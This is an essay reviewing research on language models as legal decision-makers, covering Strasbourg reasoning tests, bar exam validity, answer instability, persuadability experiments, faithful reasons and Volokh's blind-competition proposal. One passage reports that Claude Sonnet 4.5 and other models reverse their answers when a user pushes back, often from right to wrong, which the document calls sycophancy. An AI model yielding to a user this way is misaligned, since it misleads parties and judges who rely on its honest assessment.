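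The explanation is probably incomplete. Models also train on journalism, history and legal scholarship, including the realists' own writing about what influences judges. The models in Katz and Zamir's study became less formalist when asked to predict judges' decisions, which suggests that they had learned something about how judges' actual practice differs from the official account of it. It is also unclear how much of that practice a model should copy, since it includes both useful knowledge, such as that a rule would produce absurd results in a certain kind of case, and unhelpful influences, such as a defendant's charm.

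Posner acknowledges that the models recognise patterns across recurring facts very well and that their opinions can be hard to tell from human ones. He expects judges to rely on them increasingly without always admitting it. But he would rather have a person decide a case that could go either way: "I want a human to flip the coin so ..." Better models would not change that preference, because it is about who is accountable for the choice.

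### The steps of a human rights judgment

Posner and Saran mostly counted outcomes. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Strasbourg cases and found no sign that it could predict rulings, but they were more interested in the quality of its written reasoning. All the cases fell under Article 10 of the Convention, on freedom of expression. In such cases the court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last question is about proportionality, or whether the restriction went further than its aim justified.

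GPT-5.4 received the court's account of the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited, so it did not have to find them. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert compared its answers with the court's own reasoning in 22 cases. They recorded whether each step was present and rated how complete it was from 1 to 5. The language models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same.

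| Instructions given to GPT-5.4 | Steps present (students) | Completeness (students) | Completeness (model graders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| An expert's description of the four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| The court's own guide to Article 10 | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 |

GPT-5.4 followed the structure of the doctrine well. Even with minimal instructions, it usually went through all four steps, and the one it missed most often, lawfulness, was absent from only about a tenth of its answers. It never cited a paragraph that did not exist. It found more than 80% of the factual paragraphs in its input that the court had relied on. However, it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the court cited about 13, which suggests it was less good at telling which facts mattered.

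Raina and colleagues call the substance of the reasoning shallow, even though the answers scored around 4 out of 5. They base this criticism more on a close reading of examples than on the scores. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, the authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Given the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 analysed lawfulness at length but concluded only that its analysis "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness. An unlawful interference violates the Convention, so a judge who made that finding could have stopped there. GPT-5.4 went on to the next step without making or rejecting the finding. It had also relied on a lower Turkish court whose decision the country's Constitutional Court had overturned.

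Neither side disputed that the interference was lawful, so the Strasbourg court accepted that it was. GPT-5.4 did not have the parties' submissions, so it could not have taken this into account. Failing to reach a conclusion was a fault in its reasoning, but leaning towards a different conclusion from the court's may not have been.

GPT-5.4 handled proportionality less well. The court accepted that photocopies are riskier than published books, because someone can hide a message among many loose pages and prison staff cannot reasonably check them all. GPT-5.4 missed this. Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to tacit knowledge, here the court's understanding of what it takes to run a prison securely. This is a more specific form of the worry about formalist models, since GPT-5.4 identified the need to assess whether the restriction was necessary but overlooked the practical problem that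 led the court to think it was.

The three model graders agreed with one another much more than the students did. On completeness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are consistent but cannot replace people.

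The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The students gave most answers a 4 or a 5, and on 87% of completeness ratings they were within a point of one another, so little variation was left for anyone to match. If 0.09 is taken roughly as the reliability of one student's ratings, the standard formula for the average of three gives

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect grader's scores would be expected to correlate with such an average at only about √0.23, or 0.48, which is not far above GPT-5.5's 0.33. These correlations don't show whether the students or the models were better graders. In University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner notes that the mark a professor gives the first exam influences the marks for later ones, whereas a model does not tire or drift in the same way.

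### What exam results measure

Exams are a much easier way to compare models with lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for entry to the profession, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) argue that such scores are weak evidence of how well a model can do legal work.

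They suspect that the training data may have contained the questions or very similar ones. They could not check this for the bar exam because OpenAI does not publish its training data, but they report that GPT-4 solved most problems on a programming competition website that dated from before its training ended, and failed on those that came later. Even if a particular exam question was not in the training data, many like it probably were, in textbooks and court cases, so a model may need only shallow reasoning to answer it.

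Their other main objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam is supposed to show that someone is ready to serve clients, but it emphasises knowledge of legal subjects and neglects practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. Critics complained about this long before language models existed. The exam is still informative about people, because a person who can analyse an exam problem can usually learn to analyse a client's. Nobody has established the same link for models. Kapoor and colleagues add that the exam gives most weight to what language models do best.

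The recent mathematical proofs weaken the suspicion about memory, and researchers can test it directly by writing new questions. Higher scores don't answer the objection about validity, because even an A+ on a law school final would be a grade for answering a question whose facts a professor had already chosen. In an exam question about the deposit dispute, the professor would state when the gouge by the door appeared, or that nobody knows, while the judge has to work that out from two people who contradict each other.

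Some newer tests come closer to legal work. Salinas and co-authors (2026) used 40 questions about contract law that called for reasoning and for weighing competing arguments. Law professors and two Google systems (Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM with access to the casebook) wrote short answers. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They generally preferred the models' answers, and flagged 3.5% of these as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. Because experts compared whole answers, a model could not succeed just by choosing the right option from a list. But the task was to explain the law to students, which can be done very well by setting out both sides clearly without deciding between them.

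Models' results also depend on the format of the exam. Raina and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Indian law exams by Juvekar and others, in which leading models beat the best human candidates on multiple-choice papers but consistently failed at long-form reasoning. Those models are now old, and newer ones may write better essays, but the difference still shows why a high mark on one kind of paper should not be taken as evidence of ability on the other.

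Kapoor and colleagues want legal experts to help design tests. Their example is LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks that lawyers and AI researchers built together. Vals AI's October 2026 ranking, *LegalBench*, put Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 87.03%. Models improved greatly at other work over those months, so a gain of a point and a half suggests that LegalBench no longer separates strong models well. Lawyers might disagree with the answer key on some of the questions still marked wrong.

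Kapoor and colleagues expect this problem to recur, because the legal tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate. Lawyers can supply the right answer when the task is sorting requests for help by area of law, but usually not when it is drafting an argument. Judging varies in the same way. Posner and Saran could report a perfect score for Wyoming because its rule leaves almost nothing to argue about, but they could not have calculated a percentage for a dispute about "ordinary wear". For tasks without clear answers, Kapoor and colleagues recommend watching how professionals use the tools in their daily work, which is slow and expensive. A comparable test of judging would give judges and models the same complete case files, with conflicting evidence and arguments from both sides, and ask experienced appeal judges to assess the rulings without knowing which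 ones came from models.

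## How models respond to opposing arguments in hard cases

In court, two parties argue for opposite results, and the judge must consider both. Lawyers call this principle *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". Lord Reid traced it back many centuries in English law in *Ridge v Baldwin (No 1)* (1963), a case about a police authority that had dismissed its chief constable without a hearing. According to Oxford University Press' *Due process*, the House of Lords held that the dismissal was void, and later reviews did not cure it because the constable still had no chance to contest the material against him.

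Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the principle that a judge should hear both sides. It is fair to the parties, and it makes the judge more likely to get the answer right. A hearing serves neither purpose if the judge has already made up her mind, so she must be open to persuasion. But if she always sides with the more skilful lawyer, the result depends on who could afford one. Suttle and Lillis call this dependence persuadability, and quote the philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness".

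In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) held that the parties' chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments is what defines adjudication. He therefore rejected the view that adjudication needs only a judge, which would allow a litigant to offer no argument or agree to a throw of the dice.

### One question, asked twenty times

Some language models have answered hard legal questions more randomly than their users probably realised. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 such questions to three leading models of 2024, asking each model every question twenty times.

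The questions came from US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. In these cases, qualified judges read the same filings and wrote careful opinions for opposite results, which is good though imperfect evidence that competent lawyers disagree. A judge may dissent for political reasons, and a unanimous panel may also have found its case difficult.

OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers told it to change the names, make both arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its twenty answers did not all name the same winner.

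Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable even if the model gave the same answer nineteen times out of twenty, and GPT-4o and Gemini were nearly that consistent on many of their unstable questions. The models agreed with the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, but with each other 70% to 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers.

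A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently. A user who reads one good analysis therefore can't tell from it that the next run might reach the opposite answer.

The litigants in those appeals also depended on luck, since a different panel of judges might have reached the opposite result. But once judges have a case, they are not allowed to decide it by chance. Virginia's highest court removed a judge from office for settling a custody question by tossing a coin.

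Newer models vary less but are still not fully consistent. Suttle and Lillis asked several leading models of late 2025 to decide split appeals without any arguments, and the models gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on contracts, warns that a model can be consistent by repeating the same error. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a model can also become more stable when asked the same question again but less stable when the question is reworded.

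### Better and worse advocates

Unlike Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Suttle and Lillis varied the arguments. They used fifteen split decisions, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The o1 model again wrote the summaries.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis tested twenty judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

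They assigned the advocates to sides at random. If a judge always found for the tenant in the deposit dispute, each advocate would argue for the tenant about half the time and so win about half the time. An advocate who wins much more often than that must owe the extra wins to its arguments. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other,

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

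If one advocate wins 70 of 100 trials and the other wins 30, the score is |70 − 30| / 200 = 0.20, so the stronger advocate's win rate was 20 percentage points above 50%. The score ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Suttle and Lillis calculate a judge's overall score by adding the differences in wins for all six pairings of advocates and dividing by twice the total number of trials.

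All twenty judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, usually GPT-4o, between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The lowest averages somewhat overstate the effect. The formula counts a lead by either advocate, so with about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 by chance. Three of the advocates also served as judges, and a model might favour arguments that resemble its own writing. Such a preference cannot explain the results for judges such as DeepSeek, which wrote none of the arguments.

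### A firm view or no view

A judge may score low because it formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis used several further tests to distinguish between these explanations. The table gives results for seven of the judges. The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

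| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
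| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the last two tests, so those figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

One experiment tested directly whether the judges held firm views. A judge with a firm view should keep favouring the same side of a case, whoever argues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 13 of the 15 cases and GPT-5 nano in 8, but the pattern across all twenty judges was too weak to be conclusive.

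Another test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference. The result changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some models had a clear position bias. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party presented first only 35% of the time. GPT-5 nano had no such preference overall, but its result changed in 58% of trials, compared with about half for a coin toss. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found the same pattern outside law. Its model judges had only a modest average preference for the first of two texts, but they kept their verdict in just 65% of comparisons after the texts were swapped.

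The order of the arguments may have affected the best judges less than these figures suggest. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two identical runs of such a model can disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of the time, which is more than the 11% of answers that changed when the order was reversed. Repeating each trial in the original order would have been a better control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain why 18% of its answers changed.

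The judges differed most clearly in the one-sided test. Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then again with only an argument for the other side, written by GPT-5.1. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their answer 7% to 19% of the time, while GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time and Magistral Small 86%. Yet these two smaller models had scored low on persuadability when given arguments for both sides. Their low scores therefore probably reflect an inability to compare arguments, whereas the large models' low scores are better evidence of a view of their own.

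In a variation, the judge also saw its own earlier answer before a user argued against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that other recent models grading non-legal material also changed their answers when challenged, usually from right to wrong.

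### What makes an argument win

A good advocate can improve a decision by noticing a point that the other side missed, such as that a cheap mat would have protected the floor. But an advocate may also make one answer more attractive just by presenting familiar points more eloquently, which gives the judge no new information.

To distinguish these effects, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their arguments after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case. If legal content mattered, the summary should have helped the weaker advocates most. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but not significantly for any of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o argue against itself, giving only one side the summary, and did the same with GPT-5.1. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32, though only one result was significant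 by itself. Suttle and Lillis calculate a 0.4% probability that the side with the summary would win all eight by chance. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but the four judges ruled on arguments from the same bank.

They also compared persuadability across the three jurisdictions. Models are probably most accurate on American law and least accurate on Irish law, so a model judge that responds to legal content might be more persuadable in American cases, where it can identify strong arguments. Persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But each jurisdiction had only five cases, so the difference may instead be because the American ones were more evenly balanced.

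Arguments based mainly on the text of the law did better than those based on its purpose, which would fit the formalism that Posner and Saran found. But advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. Legal content seems to have had some influence, but the experiments cannot show how much.

Emotional appeals seem to have less effect. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement by the defendant. Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions. With fifteen of the models, it made verdicts slightly harsher on average. Wu compares this with studies in which most human jurors kept their first impression. The findings don't contradict Suttle and Lillis's, because Suttle and Lillis compared a good argument with a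 worse one, not a statement with none.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the judge models consistently did. The models may have been responding to something the graduates considered unimportant. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are a poor standard for judging the models.

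### A party with a weaker advocate

When GPT-4o argued against GPT-5.1, the weaker GPT-4o won about a third of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and about a tenth of the time with DeepSeek-chat. A tenant who prepares her case with an old free chatbot would be in a similar position against a landlord who pays for a much better one. Her chances would depend on which model the court used as well as on her own.

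*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) argues that a very persuadable model gives an advantage to anyone who can pay for the best advocate, human or artificial. Courts already have this inequality, and such a model would either reproduce it or increase it. Nobody has given the same arguments to human judges, so it is not known which would happen, and the experiment cannot show that a model is more easily swayed than the judge it might advise.

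Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to an ordinary claim. There were only fifteen cases, all of them hard. Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to answer easy questions correctly whatever the advocates argue, so the advocates' skill probably matters less in most disputes. The advocates also could not reply to each other, and a reply might help the weaker side expose a bad argument. On the other hand, o1 had already picked out the relevant facts for both sides. A tenant without a lawyer has to do that herself and may not realise that a dated photograph of the floor could win her case.

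Making models less open to argument would not necessarily protect weaker parties. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied small models that read the facts of criminal cases largely as prosecutors had described them. One model wrongly convicted 53% of the innocent defendants in a set of Chinese cases, some of which the dataset's creators had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. When the model played a defence lawyer who challenged each step, as well as the judge, that figure fell to 11%, but wrongful acquittals rose from 4% to 34%. In criminal law, wrongful acquittals are considered less serious than wrongful convictions, but the increase suggests that the lawyer mostly made the judge more lenient, without making it much better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight,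 not an aid to reasoning.

Better tools could also increase the advantage of well-funded parties. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes AI lawyers that improve by practising against each other and revising their arguments in response to scores. Wu notes that some lawyers already rehearse cases before simulated juries. If a court announced which model it used, a well-funded party could test hundreds of drafts on that model and file the most successful one, which it could not do with a human judge.

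Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal AI tool to measure and disclose how persuadable it is. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle adds that a tool limited to "research and case analysis" still shapes the decisions of judges who are short of time. A court could run each case twice, switching the order of the parties, and treat a changed result as a warning that the model's answer is unreliable. It could also have one model write the best argument for each side, then compare the result based on those arguments with the result based on the parties' own submissions. If the tenant won only when both sides had equally good arguments, the judge would have a reason to look again at what the tenant's submission had left out, and to let the landlord respond to it.

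## Giving reasons and making law

Once the judge in the deposit dispute has reached a decision, she has to give her reasons. Suppose she orders the landlord to return the $900 but writes only "judgment for the tenant". The landlord cannot tell whether he lost because chair marks are ordinary wear or because he failed to prove that the gouge was new. He needs to know this before he appeals, since an appeal court will correct a mistake about the law but usually accepts a trial judge's findings of fact. Other landlords also cannot tell whether they should start supplying chair mats.

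### What written reasons are for

Reasons let the people bound by a ruling understand and challenge it. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the principles of the rule of law, along with treating like cases alike and holding lawmakers to their own laws.

Having to write reasons also constrains the judge. If she wants to find for the tenant because the landlord was rude in court, she needs a ground that would apply even if the landlord had been polite. The American judge Roger Traynor called putting a decision into writing "thinking at its hardest". In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) notes that judges sometimes start writing, find that the opinion they had planned does not work, and switch to a different one.

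Later courts need a ruling's reasons to know what it decided. A statute binds people whatever its sponsors said in its favour, but Re points out that English and American courts merge their orders with their justifications. A precedent's rule gets much of its content from the surrounding reasoning. An appeal court may also send a case back for "proceedings consistent with this opinion", and the lower court must read the opinion to find out what to do.

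American courts deny many appeals in one line, without giving reasons, and Re expects AI to make it easy to attach an explanation to each denial. Such an explanation might have nothing to do with why the judges denied the appeal. That could be worse than giving no explanation, because a party might spend money contesting a point that made no difference to the decision.

### Explanations that are too thin to use

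Researchers who build models to predict rulings have tried to make them explain their predictions. Medvedeva finds that many of these "explainable" models give explanations too limited to be usable. Some predict an outcome and highlight sentences in the case. For the deposit dispute, such a model might highlight "the tenant used a desk chair on wheels for four years". The landlord still would not know whether the four years counted for the tenant, because the marks were normal after that much use, or against the tenant, who had plenty of time to buy a mat.

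Other models write out an argument. In legal syllogism prompting, which Jiang and Yang proposed in 2023, the model applies a legal rule to the facts to reach a conclusion. For chair marks in a rented home, the argument might be that a landlord cannot charge for ordinary wear, that chair marks are ordinary wear, and that he therefore cannot charge for them. This is valid, but the parties disagree only about whether chair marks are ordinary wear, and the syllogism gives no reason to think they are. Medvedeva warns that such output can look rigorous without adding any legal depth.

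The usual scoring method makes this hard to notice. Some researchers use ROUGE, which measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text. Suppose the court wrote "The marks left by the chair are ordinary wear." In its simplest form, ROUGE counts how many of those nine words reappear in the model's text. A model that wrote "The marks left by the chair are not ordinary wear" would get a perfect score despite reaching the opposite conclusion. A model that agreed with the court in different words might match only two or three.

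Medvedeva wrote in 2025 that researchers had rarely, if ever, checked these explanations for legal soundness. Trained law students have since assessed GPT-5.4's reasoning on Strasbourg cases in a study by Raina and colleagues. But the study measured how complete the model's reasons were, not whether those reasons had produced its result.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the ruling

An explanation can be legally sound but unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the decision. Reasons a model writes after announcing a result cannot have led to that result. Reasons it writes first can influence the result but may leave out other influences.

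Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons explain its ruling by changing one detail of the case at a time. The ruling should change if they alter a fact the model called decisive, and stay the same if they alter something it never mentioned. The order of the parties swayed some of the model judges that Suttle and Lillis tested, so any reasons for those rulings would have been incomplete unless they mentioned the order. When a model gives opposite answers to the same question, as some did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, neither analysis, however sound, can explain why the model reached one answer over the other.

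How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. An appeal court can compare the stated grounds with the law and the evidence, whatever produced them, but it cannot correct an influence that the reasons conceal. Giving reasons also constrains the decision-maker, and this function suffers more. If a model can write a convincing judgment for either side, writing one will never force it to change the result. Re expects the constraint to weaken for judges who use models for drafting too, because they will less often find that a weak position cannot be justified in writing.

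Whether a judge's stated reasons are faithful to how the decision was actually made seems to matter least for precedent, since later courts work from the text. But if models also decide the later cases, the text is a useful guide only if those models follow it. A tenant whose exercise bike marked the floor could study an earlier ruling on marks left by desk chairs and still lose because the model relied on a factor that appears nowhere in that ruling.

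### Judges also justify their rulings afterwards

Defenders of AI judges reply that human judges' reasons may be unfaithful too. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) accepts that an AI judge's opinion might not describe how it reached its decision, but he says the same is true of human judges. People often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness, and they construct an explanation afterwards. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment seem to have done this, since their reasons left out their sympathy for the defendant.

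Many judges do not write their own reasons. In the United States, assistants called law clerks draft the vast majority of judicial opinions. Re calls these drafts "ratified rationalizations" because a clerk writes the justification and the judge then officially adopts it.

A later court treats a clerk's paragraph in a judgment as the issuing court's own, and it could treat a model's paragraph the same way. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said in 2023 that he had put ChatGPT's summary of an area of law into a judgment and found it "jolly useful". He already knew the answer and had been about to write a similar paragraph himself, so the summary gave his own reasons in ChatGPT's words.

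The comparison is weaker on sincerity. Volokh agrees that people would condemn a judge who admitted choosing a result to please voters. They expect her to act on her real views, and he accepts that an AI judge has none. Scale also matters. Human judges have different biases, so a party who loses because of one judge's bias may win before others on appeal. If every court used the same model, a hidden influence on its rulings would affect every case.

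Models have the advantage that researchers can run the same case thousands of times with one fact changed, whereas a human judge would remember the case. Better testing and training could therefore make a model's reasons more faithful than a judge's, and the objection that a decision-maker's reasons are unfaithful would then count against the judge.

### Judges who make law

Valvoda and colleagues object to automating judges for another reason. Most of the datasets they examine consist of judgments, so a model trained on them learns to do what judges do, which in a common law system includes making law. When the appeal court ruled that sofa dents were ordinary wear, it settled one dispute and also made a rule for later tenancies.

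Valvoda and colleagues argue that a model trained on past judgments will be backward-looking and cannot help adapt the law to society's needs. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer, illustrates the worry. Earlier authority mostly favoured the manufacturer, and the House of Lords ruled for the woman who sued by only three votes to two. A model rewarded for matching earlier rulings would probably have produced the dissenters' result.

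Better models can solve part of this problem. Current models can take account of new statutes and rulings they are given, and can argue for changing the law if asked. It is harder to train a model to recognise which changes would be good, because people disagree about that for moral and political reasons, and past judgments record only what courts chose, not whether those choices were good.

Judgments are also an incomplete record of the arguments. A judge mostly cites precedents that support her conclusion, so her judgment is likely to omit some that the losing side relied on. The omissions matter for making law because a later court may revive a losing argument. Valvoda and colleagues want researchers to collect lawyers' written arguments as well, and to concentrate on tools for lawyers. It is easier to measure whether a lawyer's argument persuades judges than whether a judge has improved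 the law, and a lawyer's mistake does not become a precedent.

Valvoda and colleagues describe three problems that would remain even if a model fully matched human performance on legal tasks. Using the model would concentrate power, make the legal system more fragile and leave it unclear who was accountable. England has 3,174 judicial posts, and the people in them work separately and can check one another. Replacing them with a single system would remove many of those checks. The system could also create precedents so quickly that a bad rule about deposits governed thousands of tenancies before anyone had tested it.

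A better model would not solve the first two problems, since an excellent model used everywhere concentrates as much power as a mediocre one. But courts could reduce both by using several independent models or by keeping human judges on appeal. Under one proposal discussed by Valvoda and colleagues, software would replace the lower judges and human judges would review its decisions. A model could then decide the deposit dispute, and a human appeal court could settle whether the sofa ruling covers desk chairs. If appeals were optional, though, the law would develop only when somebody appealed, and both parties might decide that $900 was not worth an appeal.

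Part of the accountability problem would be harder to remove. A human judge lives under the rules she makes, and may notice that one works badly when it affects her. A model, however well it reasons about tenancies, never rents a flat and so cannot discover a bad tenancy rule this way. This argument is not very strong for a single judge, because judges who own their homes often decide tenancy cases. It is stronger for judges as a group, who between them rent, drive, divorce and pay tax.

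### The same drafts in every court

Models could make the law more uniform even without replacing judges. Canadian judges may not delegate their decisions to AI, but some use it to help write judgments. The Slaw column *Resisting the Echo Chamber* describes how a judge who starts from a model's text gradually becomes its editor instead of the author of her own judgment. The columnist fears that if many judges rely on the same few models, their arguments will converge and the common law will have fewer ways to develop.

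The column cites several studies in support. One found that essays by different companies' models repeated the same small set of arguments, a pattern the researchers called "argument collapse". In another group of studies, human essays taken together had two to eight times as much creative content as AI essays, and changing GPT-4's prompts and settings did not remove the gap. Researchers also had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos. It tended to recommend prosecution even when the evidence was minimal or the prompt asked for the defence's perspective.

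The essay studies are only indirect evidence about courts, since originality matters more in an essay than in a judgment. The columnist accepts that some conformity is good and mentions the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan's argument for standardising written reasons further. A common layout, for example, would help a tenant without a lawyer find the part that explains why she lost. It is also uncertain whether judges' styles will converge. Re expects AI to raise weak writers to a common standard, but also to let judges adopt any voice they like.

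If judges draft with the same language model, their reasons could become uniform, which would be a serious problem for appeal courts. Three trial judges might all treat chair marks on a rented floor as ordinary wear but give different reasons: tenants must be free to furnish a home, such marks are unavoidable, or the landlord could have supplied a mat. An appeal court could compare how each reason would work in other cases. If the judges had each edited a draft from the same model, the court would see the same reason three times and might mistake the repetition for independent agreement. The agreement would not be independent even if a better model supplied a better reason.

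A reader's comment under the Slaw column suggests a way to measure convergence. Researchers could track how many different authorities judges cite and how similarly they word their judgments, and compare the results with those from before AI drafting. They would have to allow for changes in the kinds of cases that reach court.

### Volokh's blind competition

Volokh would let a program decide cases, and even make law, if its opinions were good enough and it was secure against hacking. He wrote before any program could do this. In the competition he proposes, the program and about ten average human judges would write opinions on the same ten or so cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would assess the opinions without knowing who or what had written them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge of the kind it might replace. Volokh doesn't require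 it to be perfect, because human judges aren't.

The panel would ask which opinions persuade it. Volokh prefers this to asking which are correct, because experts disagree about correctness and often think that several answers are defensible. He reasons that a program able to write winning arguments for lawyers would need only a small addition to become a judge. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, and then compare them. If M(r) is the best opinion for result r, and P measures how persuasive an opinion is to the panel, the program chooses

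the result r for which P(M(r)) is highest.

Finding facts would need a separate competition, in which the contestants watched recorded testimony from witnesses who were lying, mistaken or telling the truth.

Volokh thinks it doesn't matter how a judicial opinion is produced. He imagines a Judge Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If a panel found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, he would choose Robby. He treats compassion the same way, because he thinks the parties need a compassionate judgment, whatever produced it.

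He also responds to the worry about centralised power. Developers could offer rival AI judges with different judicial philosophies, elected politicians could choose among them, and courts could replace them every three years or so. Several independently designed programs could vote on factual questions. This would give the public more control over AI judges than Americans have over federal judges, who serve for life.

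His proposal usefully compares machines with actual judges, including their cost, delays and prejudices. It is also less hypothetical than it was in 2019. Models have done well in one blind comparison, by Salinas and co-authors, although it tested explanations for students, not rulings.

The persuasion test is least convincing in hard cases. Suppose the best opinion for the tenant would persuade 80% of the panel and the best one for the landlord 79%. The program would find for the tenant, although the difference might come from a well-written sentence. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of experience resisting manipulation, and that one cannot reasonably ask for more than their agreement. But one could also show them the program's best opinion for the losing side. If they found both equally persuasive, the competition would have shown only that the program writes well, and not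 that it can decide which side should win.

Volokh also acknowledges that when the program makes law, writing a good new rule requires predicting how people will respond to it, and the panel's own predictions are unreliable. He thinks the competition would still be the best measure available, since people choosing a human judge face the same difficulty.

### Someone who can defend the reasons

A blind competition hides who wrote each opinion, but some critics consider the author essential. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira regards giving reasons as part of judicial power itself, not merely a safeguard. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. De Oliveira would therefore allow AI to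 support a decision but not to substitute for one, and the test is whether reasoning written by a human remains the legally operative act.

De Oliveira also argues that pattern-matching systems can offer only correlations, not reasons specific to the case. That is true of a risk score, but a language model can discuss the facts of a particular case, such as the tenant's chair and the landlord's floor. If human authorship requires the judge to write every word, it rules out opinions drafted by clerks. But if she may adopt a clerk's draft, it is unclear why she could not adopt a model's draft after checking it equally carefully. It is more useful to require that she be able to defend the reasons. Lord Justice Birss could have defended his paragraph, whereas a judge who signs a draft without reading it could not defend it.

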